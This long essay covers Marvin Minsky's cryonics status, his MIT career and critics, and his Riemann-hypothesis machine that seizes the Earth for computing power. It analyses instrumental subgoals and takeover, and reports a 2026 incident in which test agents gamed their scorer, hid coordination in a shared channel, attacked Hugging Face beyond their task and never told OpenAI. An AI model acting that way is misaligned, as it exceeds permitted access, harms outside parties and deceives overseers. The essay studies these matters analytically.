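Minsky died on 24 January 2016, and newspapers reported it the next day. Many people asked whether Alcor had preserved him. On 27 January Alcor published a formal reply. Alcor confirmed that he had the bracelet, had signed the open letter and was on the advisory board, and added that he had often spoken in public about overcoming ageing and about cryonics as a last resort.

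Alcor wrote that none of this necessarily meant Minsky had preservation arrangements when he died, and that it "neither confirms nor denies" whether he did.

Alcor then explained why it might refuse to confirm or deny that a person had arrangements. Members could let Alcor release their details freely or only to other members, or they could ask for confidentiality that either ended once Alcor had preserved them or continued afterwards. A refusal could mean that the person had no arrangements, even if they once had, or that they had chosen to be known only to other members or to stay confidential permanently. Alcor would therefore have published the same statement whether Minsky had let his membership lapse or had been preserved after asking for privacy.

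Alcor soon stopped offering the option of telling only other members. It began letting people choose privacy for a fixed number of years after preservation, but too late for Minsky to use this option.

No reliable evidence has since emerged about whether Minsky was preserved. In 2024 Alcor's list of publicly named patients included three people from 2016 but not Minsky, though the list leaves out anyone who asked for confidentiality. A copy of Wikipedia's *List of people who arranged for cryonics* lists him among the preserved, with the year 2016, citing only a page on a site called Cryonics Wiki.

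## The Riemann hypothesis example

In the same years that Minsky was encouraging people to welcome machine successors, he also described a dangerous machine whose task is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics. The machine takes over the Earth, or in some versions the solar system, to get more computers for this task, not out of any desire to rule.

The task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero, apart from some easily found exceptions, lies on the vertical line where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below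 a trillion, and a standard formula comes within 40,000 of that number. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

### From a theorem to the solar system

The reasoning goes like this:

1. People give a machine one goal, which is to find out whether the hypothesis is true. It attaches no value to anything else.
2. They let the machine choose the means.
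3. More computing power always improves its chance of success, even if only slightly.
4. Getting more computers therefore becomes an instrumental subgoal. So does getting metal, electricity and factories, and so does stopping anyone who might switch the machine off.
5. People, farms and cities use matter and energy that could go into computing. The machine places no value on them, so it takes what they use.

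Suppose the machine has a 99 per cent chance of success with the computers in one data centre, and a 99.9 per cent chance with the whole Earth. Whoever asked for the proof would be happy with 99 per cent, but the machine's only goal is the answer, so it would use the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, made this point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that the gain from converting the whole solar system might be "extremely minor", but a machine would still pursue it unless its goals gave it a reason to leave things as they are.

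Yudkowsky called such subgoals convergent, because machines with very different final goals would arrive at them. He listed curiosity and self-enhancement as convergent subgoals that designers might find useful, and turning human bodies into computers as one to avoid.

### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion depends most on the machine having no goal except getting the answer. If its goals also included even a modest penalty for harming people, an extra 0.9 percentage points of probability would not outweigh the penalty for billions of deaths. The penalty wouldn't have to summarize human values accurately to prevent this disaster, although it might allow others.

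It also matters how much the extra computing helps. Minsky had another version of the example, about perfect chess, where the use for the hardware is easy to see. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Storing the best move for each, at 100,000 atoms per position, would take more than a third of the atoms in the Earth, though cleverer methods would need far fewer.

Brute force is much less useful on the Riemann hypothesis. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but checking zeros can only refute the hypothesis. If it is true, a machine that did nothing else would never finish and could always use another computer. Trying every string of symbols in search of a proof is hardly better. With an alphabet of ten symbols, making the proof one symbol longer multiplies the work by ten. A machine that expanded from a 60,000-tonne data centre to the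 whole Earth would have 10¹⁷ times as much material, but could only search for proofs 17 symbols longer. If it valued only the answer and could take the Earth without risk, it would do so even for that small gain.

But seizing the Earth would be risky. Suppose people would switch the machine off for good if it failed, and it would almost certainly find the proof if it succeeded. Then it should try only if it is more likely to succeed than to find the proof without seizing the Earth. On these assumptions, a machine that is stuck is more dangerous than one that is making progress. A machine with a 90 per cent chance of finding the proof should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, while one with a 1 per cent chance should try even if it will probably fail, as long as its chance of success is above 1 per cent.

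The machine also has to know that computers exist and that it could acquire some. A program that only rewrites formulas cannot plan a power station, however good it is at mathematics. Drexler relied on this limitation in 2015 when he included "superintelligent theorem provers" among the narrow specialists that people might build. Such provers would compute with the resources people assigned to them and stop after delivering an answer.

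### Would a smaller task be safe?

Settling a conjecture is already a limited task in that it ends once the machine has the answer. Yudkowsky called this a once-off goal and pointed out that the machine would place no value on its own survival afterwards. He wasn't sure whether it would then become inactive, carry on with some leftover subgoal or act at random. This limit offers little protection, because the machine takes over the solar system before it finds the proof.

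It may also never treat the task as finished. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, explains that once the machine has apparently made ten, it always gains more by checking again than by stopping, because it can never be completely sure of the number. The same problem arises with a proof. If each independent check misses an error one time in a thousand, three checks leave a one-in-a-billion chance that the proof is wrong, and a fourth would lower that chance further.

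People could tell the machine to stop when it is 99 per cent sure. That makes the extra checks unnecessary, but any method that reaches 99 per cent is then acceptable, including seizing the Earth.

Limiting the means works better. People could ask the machine to spend a million processor-hours on the problem and then report whatever it has found. If it really had this goal, more computers would be useless to it. The designers would still have to define a processor-hour carefully, or the machine might persuade someone else to run a copy of it that didn't count. They would also have to make the limit part of the machine's goal. If they only impose the limit from outside, on a machine that has a use for unlimited computing, getting around it becomes another instrumental subgoal.

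### Who heard it from Minsky

Minsky does not seem to have written the example down. The evidence for it comes from people who heard him or repeated what he had said. The closest passages in his known work are from the mid-1980s, when he warned about servants who misread our goals and said in a speech that anyone with a goal makes subgoals.

The earliest version anyone remembers is about chess, and Drexler heard it in about 1990. In his account, Minsky also talked about a baby, for whom the enormous task of learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, just as acquiring computers could be a subgoal of playing perfect chess. The baby shows that a small want leading to a huge project is not inherently sinister. Whether the project does any harm depends on what else the baby or the machine cares about and what it can do.

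The earliest written record of the Riemann version seems to be *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a message that Yudkowsky posted online on 27 February 2001. He described a meeting the previous autumn at which Minsky had talked about giving an AI the Riemann hypothesis to solve, and the AI turning the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Yudkowsky called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and said his forthcoming paper credited it to Minsky. The paper came out in June as *Creating Friendly AI*. By then, he wrote, people asked about mistakes of this kind more often than almost any others.

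Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credited Minsky in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Writers usually cite the 2003 edition. In their version, the machine takes only the Earth's resources.

Drexler wrote an endorsement for *Creating Friendly AI*, so he had presumably read the Riemann version before he published his own recollection in 2015, and it could have influenced his memory. But he remembered a different problem, and a baby that Yudkowsky's account doesn't mention, so he was probably recalling a real conversation. The LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* is rather cautious in saying that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Two people heard him use it, about ten years apart, but it is harder to know whether anybody had thought of it before him.

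### The exchange in autumn 2000

The meeting was a Foresight Institute gathering for its senior associates. Yudkowsky was 21 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a new charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave a talk that touched on Friendly AI, his term for AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals, and Minsky spoke next. Yudkowsky is the only source for what happened, and Minsky does not seem to have left an account.

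During the discussion after Minsky's talk, Yudkowsky tried to answer the Riemann example. He said that under most definitions of Friendliness, the machine would be letting a subgoal override the supergoal it was supposed to serve. Minsky interrupted to say he didn't believe anyone could give a real definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky said he would get to that after dealing with the scenario. As he remembered it, Minsky then said, "Get this person away from the microphone." Yudkowsky said "What?" and found Christine Peterson at his side, asking him to come away.

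Yudkowsky insisted that he had not been impolite and had no idea why Minsky did this. He had meant to forget about it, but he published his account because he had heard rumours of a heated argument, which were affecting people who were thinking of inviting him to speak. That gave him a reason to present himself as the calm one, but he also admitted to being hurt and gave Minsky's words only as what he believed he had heard.

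Yudkowsky explained his side of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. A Friendly AI would work on the hypothesis only because someone had asked it to, and it would grant requests only as part of serving people. If it killed the person who wanted the proof, there would be no point in finding it. He compared this to putting your shoes on before your socks. He thought there were two ways it could happen:

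- **The machine fails to foresee the consequences.** Yudkowsky thought simple warning signs could prevent this. If an action would affect a huge number of grams of matter, the machine should think much harder before taking it. He also argued that a machine intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that this wasn't Friendly.
- **The designers make the proof its only supergoal.** Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". They would be taking something that is a subgoal in their own minds and giving it to the machine without the reasons behind it. One of those reasons is that someone has to be there to hear the answer.

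Minsky's interruption addresses the weak point of this reply, which is that it works only if the machine has a supergoal that covers what people care about. In 1984 he had argued that people do not know what they want well enough to say it. If he was right, designers can't write such a supergoal and will be tempted to use a narrow one because it is much easier to specify.

Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this too. He pointed out that the example is alarming only because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, already knows that the machine is behaving badly. People recognise this without a definition, so a machine might learn to do the same. Today's language models can tell kind acts from cruel ones in most ordinary cases, though nobody gave them a definition of either. But people disagree about the hard cases, and a machine that can recognise bad behaviour may still have no reason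 to avoid it.

Yudkowsky was right that asking a machine to prove a theorem isn't enough to cause the catastrophe, and Minsky was right that most of the difficulty lies in giving it the right supergoal. Minsky didn't let Yudkowsky finish, but if he had, they might have found that they agreed on a good deal.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The best-known example of this kind is Bostrom's. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he imagined a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. The machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them.

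| | Perfect chess | Riemann hypothesis | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the machine wants matter | To build computers | To build computers | To build factories and to make paperclips |
| When it has reached its goal | When it can play perfectly from any position | When it has a proof or a disproof | Never, if it wants as many as possible |
| Why people might set the goal | Curiosity about the game | The answer is worth knowing | To run a paperclip factory |

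Minsky's versions illustrate an instrumental subgoal better than the paperclip machine does. The paperclip machine needs matter partly because paperclips are made of it, whereas a proof is only a string of symbols, so nearly everything the mathematical machine takes is a means to an end. Thoughtful people have also wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century. Asking a machine to prove it is a sensible request, while an engineer might dismiss the paperclip machine as an absurd thing to build.

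Bostrom's example better shows that intelligence might do little to improve a goal. Paperclips are nearly worthless in such numbers, yet the machine makes them brilliantly. Making paperclips also has no natural stopping point. *Superintelligence 12* lists both machines as examples of what Bostrom called infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns most of the available resources into equipment for reaching its goal.

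### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complained that disaster stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that a machine could be very good at solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a fair criticism of many films, but it doesn't apply to Minsky's machine, which doesn't want to dominate anyone. Pinker's distinction even supports Minsky, because if intelligence doesn't supply a machine's goals, making the machine more intelligent won't replace a bad goal with a better one.

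A more serious objection is that a machine capable of taking over the solar system would surely understand that nobody wanted it to. Bostrom replies that it would understand and do it anyway. If its goal is to make you smile, it may know that you wanted to be happy and still find it easier to manipulate your facial muscles directly. Similarly, a tax adviser may know what a law was for and use that knowledge to find a way around it.

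One commenter on the guide proposed adding the missing conditions, so that the machine makes ten paperclips and then does nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that if designers can make it understand what a paperclip is, they can make it understand the rest. This works for a machine that is trying to do what people mean, but such a machine would probably have left the world alone without the extra words. For any other machine, designers would have to build the conditions into its goals, and "disturbing the world" is much harder to specify than a paperclip.

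The objection is stronger now than it was in 2001, when people imagined programmers typing a goal into a machine that had no information about human intentions. Developers now train models on an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further to respond as people want. Such a model can usually interpret a request correctly, but the evidence in 2026 was mixed on whether it would reliably act on that interpretation.

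### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he did so by patiently prompting a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released.

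Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The day after the release, mathematicians and programmers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, several independent programs had checked it, and two others had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

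None of these accounts mentions the model trying to acquire resources that people had not given it. If Minsky's example is read as a prediction that asking a sufficiently capable machine to settle the hypothesis would lead to disaster, this is evidence against the prediction. It does not refute the argument itself, which is about a machine whose only goal is the answer and which can take whatever it needs. Anthropic had not built a machine with that single goal, a person was directing the work, and nobody knows whether the model could have seized a significant amount of computing power if it had tried.

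An earlier failure is more informative. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude could not prove it, but raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic reported that Claude then volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. A machine that cared only about settling the hypothesis would have had little to lose by trying something desperate, but Claude settled for a partial result. This is a single case reported by the company that built the model, but it is how people would hope a stuck machine would behave.

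Yudkowsky drew a more worrying conclusion from the November proof. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. A week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

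This claim is about how capable AI has become, and it doesn't depend on whether any machine seized anything. It has some force, because an AI system that can find a proof this long may also be able to make long, effective plans. But nobody can test a plan to take over computers in advance with nearly the certainty that Lean can check a proof, because people may notice the plan and fight back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

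In July 2026, AI agents did break into somebody else's computers in pursuit of a narrow goal. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by accident. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research described what happened in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

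OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way.

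They then looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked. The goal of passing a test gave an agent a reason to deceive the scorer, therefore to learn about it, and therefore to attack another company. This has the same form as Minsky's example, and the original goal was just as harmless.

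The goal was also limited. Each agent needed one flag, and a passing score would have ended its task. The agents kept going because they were not sure the scorer would accept what they had, much as Bostrom's machine keeps counting its ten paperclips. But they had far more doubt than that machine, because they thought they would probably fail. Like the machine with a 1 per cent chance, the agents with impossible tasks had little to lose by trying something drastic.

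Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most continued. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. The objection that a capable machine would know what we meant is therefore correct about these agents, but knowing this did not stop most of them.

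The agents differed from Minsky's machine in other ways. They were trying to get information about a scoring program rather than to acquire all the world's computers. They influenced each other, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Some also had scruples. One agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", although it kept using the access it had gained. The attack tapered off after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they do not seem to have tried to take over the world so that they could continue.

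The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The basic facts are much better established than the motives, since what the agents wrote while reasoning may be an incomplete guide to why they acted as they did.

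In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that if machines were prone to failures like the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, laboratories would see many smaller ones first. The break-in fits that prediction. But he also expected such failures to become rarer as machines became more intelligent, because he thought of them mainly as mistakes about consequences. These agents were mistaken about the scorer, not about whether their assignment included attacking Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags they had worked out at the start would have passed.

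## How he held these views at MIT

Minsky taught at MIT from 1958 until shortly before he died, and there is no sign that anyone there tried to stop him from predicting that people would become machines. He had tenure and a great reputation, the Pentagon funded him with few conditions, his students loved science fiction, and he mostly kept his predictions out of his research papers. These circumstances help explain how he could make these predictions at a leading university, though they explain much less about why he wanted to.

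### "A good mathematician"

Minsky suggested that people took his ideas seriously partly because he was a mathematician. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Marvin Minsky, Ph.D*, he recalled that when he first suggested working on artificial intelligence, people told each other that it "might sound nutty, but he's a good mathematician". He thought this reasoning was "sort of fake", because mathematicians who go into psychology usually "screw up".

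He was also used to doing as he liked. In 1954 he became a Junior Fellow at Harvard, which he called being "king of the hill", since a fellow could walk into any department and work on anything for three years. He won the Turing Award in 1969, and the encyclopedia entry *Marvin Minsky* dates his election to the National Academy of Sciences to 1973. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for something like serious misconduct, so by the time he wrote about *True Names*, he was not going to lose his job over an essay.

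But the "nutty" ideas that people excused in the 1950s were neural networks and thinking machines, not uploading. John McCarthy also had the protection of a Turing Award, a permanent post and his own laboratory, and he was just as sure that machines could think, but he did not campaign for people to replace their brains.

In 1976 McCarthy commented on a draft Minsky had written about the prospects of AI, and complained that it mostly recounted the opinions of science-fiction writers. He thought they were poor guides because a story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents. He advised against giving a program you don't understand the power to act where a mistake could be disastrous. He thought it would be difficult and inappropriate to give machines motives like ours, and that people could build obedient ones that explained the consequences of every plan they were considering. He evidently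 thought the subject was worthy of a serious researcher but that Minsky had handled it badly, and he told Minsky either to discuss the prospects of AI properly or to stop promising to in the introduction.

### A million dollars a year

Around 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught Minsky psychology, went to Washington to fund computer research for the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He decided to give Minsky a million dollars a year (roughly ten million today). There were so few people to hire that it took Minsky a while to reach the full amount in spending. Minsky told Academy of Achievement that most managers have to choose between two projects, but he "never had to make a choice" and would do both.

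Minsky knew the people who approved the money. When Licklider left, according to Minsky, he handed over to "recent former students of ours" such as Larry Roberts and Ivan Sutherland. Marvin Denicoff, a playwright and linguist, administered the contracts at the Office of Naval Research. If Minsky said something wild in a magazine, the officials who read it already knew his work, and some had been in his laboratory.

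This lasted about a decade. In the early 1970s ARPA began trying to influence what the laboratory proposed to do. Neither Minsky nor Papert could cope with that, so they made Patrick Winston director. Minsky guessed that ARPA changed because he and his colleagues had not found another brilliant young person to work in Washington. Congress was probably a bigger cause, since in 1969 it had barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct relation to a military function.

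Generous funding therefore explains Minsky's speculation in the 1966 *Scientific American* article quite well, but not in the 1984 afterword or the 1994 essay, which he wrote long after money had become harder to get. If he had speculated because funding was generous, he should have become more careful in the 1970s and 1980s, but he became bolder.

### Asimov, Heinlein and Pohl

Minsky described the laboratory's first students as "obsessed and inspired perhaps as much by science fiction fantasy as scientific papers". He named Asimov, Heinlein and Pohl alongside Turing, Shannon and McCulloch. The students wrote computer games, and played one, *Spacewar*, so much that the laboratory had to ban it during the day.

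Minsky thought these students needed a special kind of courage, because most authorities did not believe AI was possible. This probably matters more than the novels, because anyone who joined the laboratory in its early years had already bet a career on something that respectable people considered impossible, and was unlikely to be shocked by another such prediction. Fifteen of Minsky's first twenty students became professors, and they took some of this attitude with them.

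Minsky's views were not especially eccentric within his laboratory, and some of his colleagues agreed with him about uploading. When the journalist Grant Fjermedal visited AI laboratories for his 1986 book *The Tomorrow Makers*, Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor who had trained in Minsky's laboratory, told him that a machine with the contents of your mind would be you. Sussman was afraid he belonged to the last generation that would have to die.

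The culture extended beyond MIT, though. Hans Moravec, who wrote more about machine successors than Minsky did, did his doctorate at McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. The fiction also had little to do with the daily work. Minsky told Horgan that his friend Asimov had refused to come and see the robots at MIT because he feared his imagination "would be weighed down by this boring realism".

### What he published where

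We can compare what Minsky wrote for researchers with what he wrote for the public at about the same time to see whether he protected himself by keeping his speculation out of the places where scientists judged his work.

Around the time of the 1966 article and the *Life* interview, which dealt with machines that outgrow their makers, he and Papert were reporting to their sponsors on computer vision and proving theorems about perceptrons. In 1980 he published his K-line theory of memory in *Cognitive Science*. He proposed that when you solve a problem, your mind makes a connection to all the agents that were active, and that you remember the solution by switching them back on. In 1994, the year of the robots essay, he also published "Negative Expertise", in which he argued that experts have to know what not to do. In 2004, a few months after he signed the open letter on cryonics, he and two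 colleagues published proposals for combining many AI methods in a machine with common sense.

| Period | Written for researchers | Written or said for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | Computer vision; what perceptrons can compute | Self-improving programs and superior beings |
| 1980–84 | How a memory switches agents back on | Machines that put their own goals first; life inside a computer |
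| 1994 | Why experts need to know what not to do | Replacement brains; robots as our children |
| 2004–07 | Combining methods to produce common sense | Cryonics; copying minds into machines |

Minsky mostly kept these views to his popular writing, but there were exceptions in both his scientific and popular work. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", the 1961 paper that set out the field's main problems, he wrote that intelligent machines might come to dominate the era that was beginning, but added that he did not intend to guess about the future. *The Society of Mind*, his most important work of theory, contains the story in which someone replaces all your brain cells with chips. *Smart Machines*, which he wrote for a popular 1995 book, does not discuss uploading or successors. It mostly explains why programs lack common sense and why the brain is a "kludge", a clumsy arrangement of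 parts that evolution added to correct the faults of older parts.

Minsky first published the argument for his most basic claim, that computers could really think, in the AI society's magazine in 1982. *Technology Review* reprinted it for a wider readership the next year.

Minsky published these opinions in *Scientific American*, so he was probably not trying to hide them from other scientists. I think he left them out of his research papers because a paper needs a result, or at least a theory that other people can work on, and nobody had any results on moving a mind into a machine. An afterword to a story about a woman who copies herself into a network needed neither. Keeping these views out of his papers may have protected his reputation, but he probably did not plan it that way.

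He seems to have regarded all of it as one subject. When he adapted his afterword to *True Names* for *The Society of Mind*, he moved whole paragraphs from commentary on a novella into a work of psychology without changing their argument. If a mind is a set of processes, and anything can carry them out, then rebuilding a mind is an engineering problem. That reasoning explains better than any fact about his job why he thought uploading was possible.

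Minsky thought uploading was desirable partly because he was impatient with human beings, and that impatience doesn't follow from his theory that minds are mechanisms. McCarthy also thought that minds were mechanisms. One can believe that a mind could run on chips and still be content to die at 80, or hope that nobody builds a machine cleverer than people.

### The Media Lab and its sponsors

The architect Nicholas Negroponte and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, founded the Media Lab, which opened in 1985. Wiesner had helped Minsky and McCarthy find their first space and money in the 1950s. Companies provided most of the lab's funding, and they came to see demonstrations of things that might become products in ten or twenty years. Minsky's chair there was named after Toshiba, the Japanese electronics company.

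The Media Lab accepted Drexler's doctorate after the engineering department declined to supervise it, which is the clearest evidence that the lab was more permissive. But this permissiveness helped Drexler more than Minsky, who already had tenure and had published his prediction about superior machines 19 years before the Media Lab opened. Minsky also still had an office at the AI Laboratory in 1993, when Horgan interviewed him there. He told Horgan that he did not consider the AI Laboratory "a serious research institution at the moment".

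Depending on companies may even have made him more cautious. In his nanotechnology talk he had stopped before discussing better brains because he feared losing sponsors. He was partly joking, but this is the only known time he held back because of money. It suggests he knew these ideas could put people off.

In 2002 the financier Jeffrey Epstein gave $100,000 through a charitable foundation to support Minsky's research, four years before his first arrest for a sex offence (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020). *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* documents the gift. MIT had hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate what he gave the university. Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to two prostitution offences, one of them involving a minor, and died in jail in 2019 while facing federal charges of sex trafficking. According to MIT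 News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, the 2002 gift was the first of ten, which totalled $850,000. He made the other nine after his conviction, to support the Media Lab or the physicist and engineer Seth Lloyd.

Braceras and colleagues found no other donation to MIT for Minsky. They reviewed more than 610,000 emails and documents, but MIT had asked them about gifts to the university and visits to its campus, so they might have missed payments Epstein made directly to anyone else. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million more pages on Epstein. The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) confirmed that these pages mention Minsky, but reported no further gift for his research.

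Minsky and Epstein also organised a conference on AI, held on St. Thomas in the US Virgin Islands in April 2002 with money from Epstein. Its subject was common sense rather than the singularity, although Vernor Vinge was one of the twenty participants. In one example they discussed, two simulated children are building with blocks, and one has to notice that the other can't reach a block and decide whether to help. There is no evidence that Epstein paid for any work by Minsky on uploading, cryonics or machine successors. Allowing for inflation, the gift was less than 2 per cent of what ARPA had once given Minsky every year.

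### Weizenbaum and Dreyfus

The strongest moral objection came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and fellow MIT professor who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. According to The Guardian (2023), he created the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and gave it the role of a psychotherapist. It picked out key words in what people typed and turned their statements into questions, without understanding any of them. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in it anyway, and that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, he worked down the hall from Minsky and Papert and had heated discussions with them.

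In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that a computer could not understand people because it had not lived a human life. It had never had a childhood, been ill or lost anyone. MIT News quotes his conclusion that neither a computer nor any other species could be brought to face "genuine human problems in human terms". He also held that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers could do them.

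Weizenbaum's argument about experience applies to some of Minsky's proposals but not others. A robot built with its knowledge already installed has never lived a human life, so Weizenbaum would expect it to be a stranger to us. An uploaded person, however, would remember a childhood, so someone could accept everything Weizenbaum wrote about experience and still think the upload understood human problems, provided it was conscious and the copy was good enough.

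ELIZA is also a problem for Minsky's appeal to what people would think of a machine that could switch between methods. People were ready to believe that ELIZA understood them, though it did little more than rearrange their own sentences. People's belief that a machine has a mind is therefore very weak evidence that it does.

Weizenbaum also worried about how people are affected by thinking of themselves as machines. In *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2000), a German interview about how AI researchers picture human beings, he said that since the Dartmouth conference they had taken the human being as their ideal but modelled what they were building on the machine. He gave Minsky's dismissive description of the brain as an example. This is a fair complaint about Minsky's tone, and perhaps about its effects, but it isn't evidence that the brain isn't a machine. McCarthy, in a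 hostile review, called Weizenbaum's earlier book *Computer Power and Human Reason* moralistic and incoherent.

Weizenbaum also objected to the source of the laboratory's money. The English version of the interview, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, introduces him as a writer who drew attention to the close connection between computer science and the military. Minsky remembered the period as a golden age of freedom, but Weizenbaum saw it as a time when computer scientists avoided asking what the Pentagon wanted their work for. Both descriptions can be true, since a sponsor may leave researchers alone and still use what they find.

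Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, had a different complaint, that people mostly do not act by following rules, even unconsciously. Someone who walks into a crowded room sees at once where to stand and whom to avoid, because they have a body and years of practice at being among people. If you write this down as facts and rules, you need more rules to determine which are relevant, and then rules for applying those. Eugene Charniak, a doctoral student in Minsky's group, ran into a similar problem when he tried to get a computer to understand children's stories for his 1972 thesis.

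This objection was largely right about the programs of the time, but it has much less force against uploading. An engineer who copies a brain one cell at a time doesn't have to know any rules for behaving in a crowded room, because the copy would have whatever the original had. Dreyfus could reply that the copy would also need a body and a world to live in, but Minsky intended to supply new bodies too.

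The laboratory treated Dreyfus badly. Papert wrote a reply to him subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", and in 1967 a chess program from MIT beat Dreyfus. The win delighted the program's builders but had little to do with common sense. Dreyfus recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Weizenbaum made a point of eating with him in public, although he did not agree with him at the time. In that group, doubting that machines would ever think was apparently more embarrassing than predicting that they would take over.

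Neither critic got Minsky into trouble, and Weizenbaum, who by 1985 was calling himself a heretic, kept his post too. Tenure is meant to protect professors in this way, so MIT's tolerance of Minsky is not evidence that the university thought he was right.

### Ask him three times

Visitors generally liked Minsky and wrote about him as a character. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein profiled him for *The New Yorker* in December 1981. In *Marvin Minsky*, a recorded reminiscence, Bernstein said he had enjoyed writing the profile, remembered a house full of gadgets, and called Minsky "one of nature's originals". Steven Levy met Minsky the following year while writing about young computer hackers. He recalled being "dazzled" by "an impish man of clear importance", in a passage reproduced on the blog page *Marvin Minsky*. Roger Schank, another AI researcher, wrote in his introduction to *Smart Machines*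 that Minsky was the smartest person he had ever known and "wonderfully childlike".

Before John Horgan visited Minsky in May 1993, colleagues warned him that Minsky might be defensive and advised him not to ask too bluntly about the falling fortunes of AI. A former associate begged Horgan not to take advantage of Minsky's liking for "outrageous utterances". The associate told him to ask whether Minsky meant each one, and said that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it".

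Horgan found Minsky restless and thought he seemed to make up his answers on the spot. He also watched him fight a mock duel with a researcher who wore the same pliers. Minsky told him that if you like something very much, you should regard it as "a kind of brain cancer", because a small part of your mind has found out how to turn off the rest. He said he had given up playing music for this sort of reason: "I had to kill the musician at some point." Yet the Academy of Achievement describes him improvising fugues for pleasure throughout his life. His claim about giving up music is the kind of remark the associate had in mind.

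The associate's rule is a good one, and Minsky's main views easily meet it. He wrote in 1966, 1984 and 1994 that machines might surpass or succeed people, and he argued for replacing or copying brains in *The Society of Mind*, the 1994 essay and the 2007 article on immortality. He had time to revise these texts. The joke about keeping us as pets doesn't meet the rule, because its only source is one journalist.

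### Did it cost him anything?

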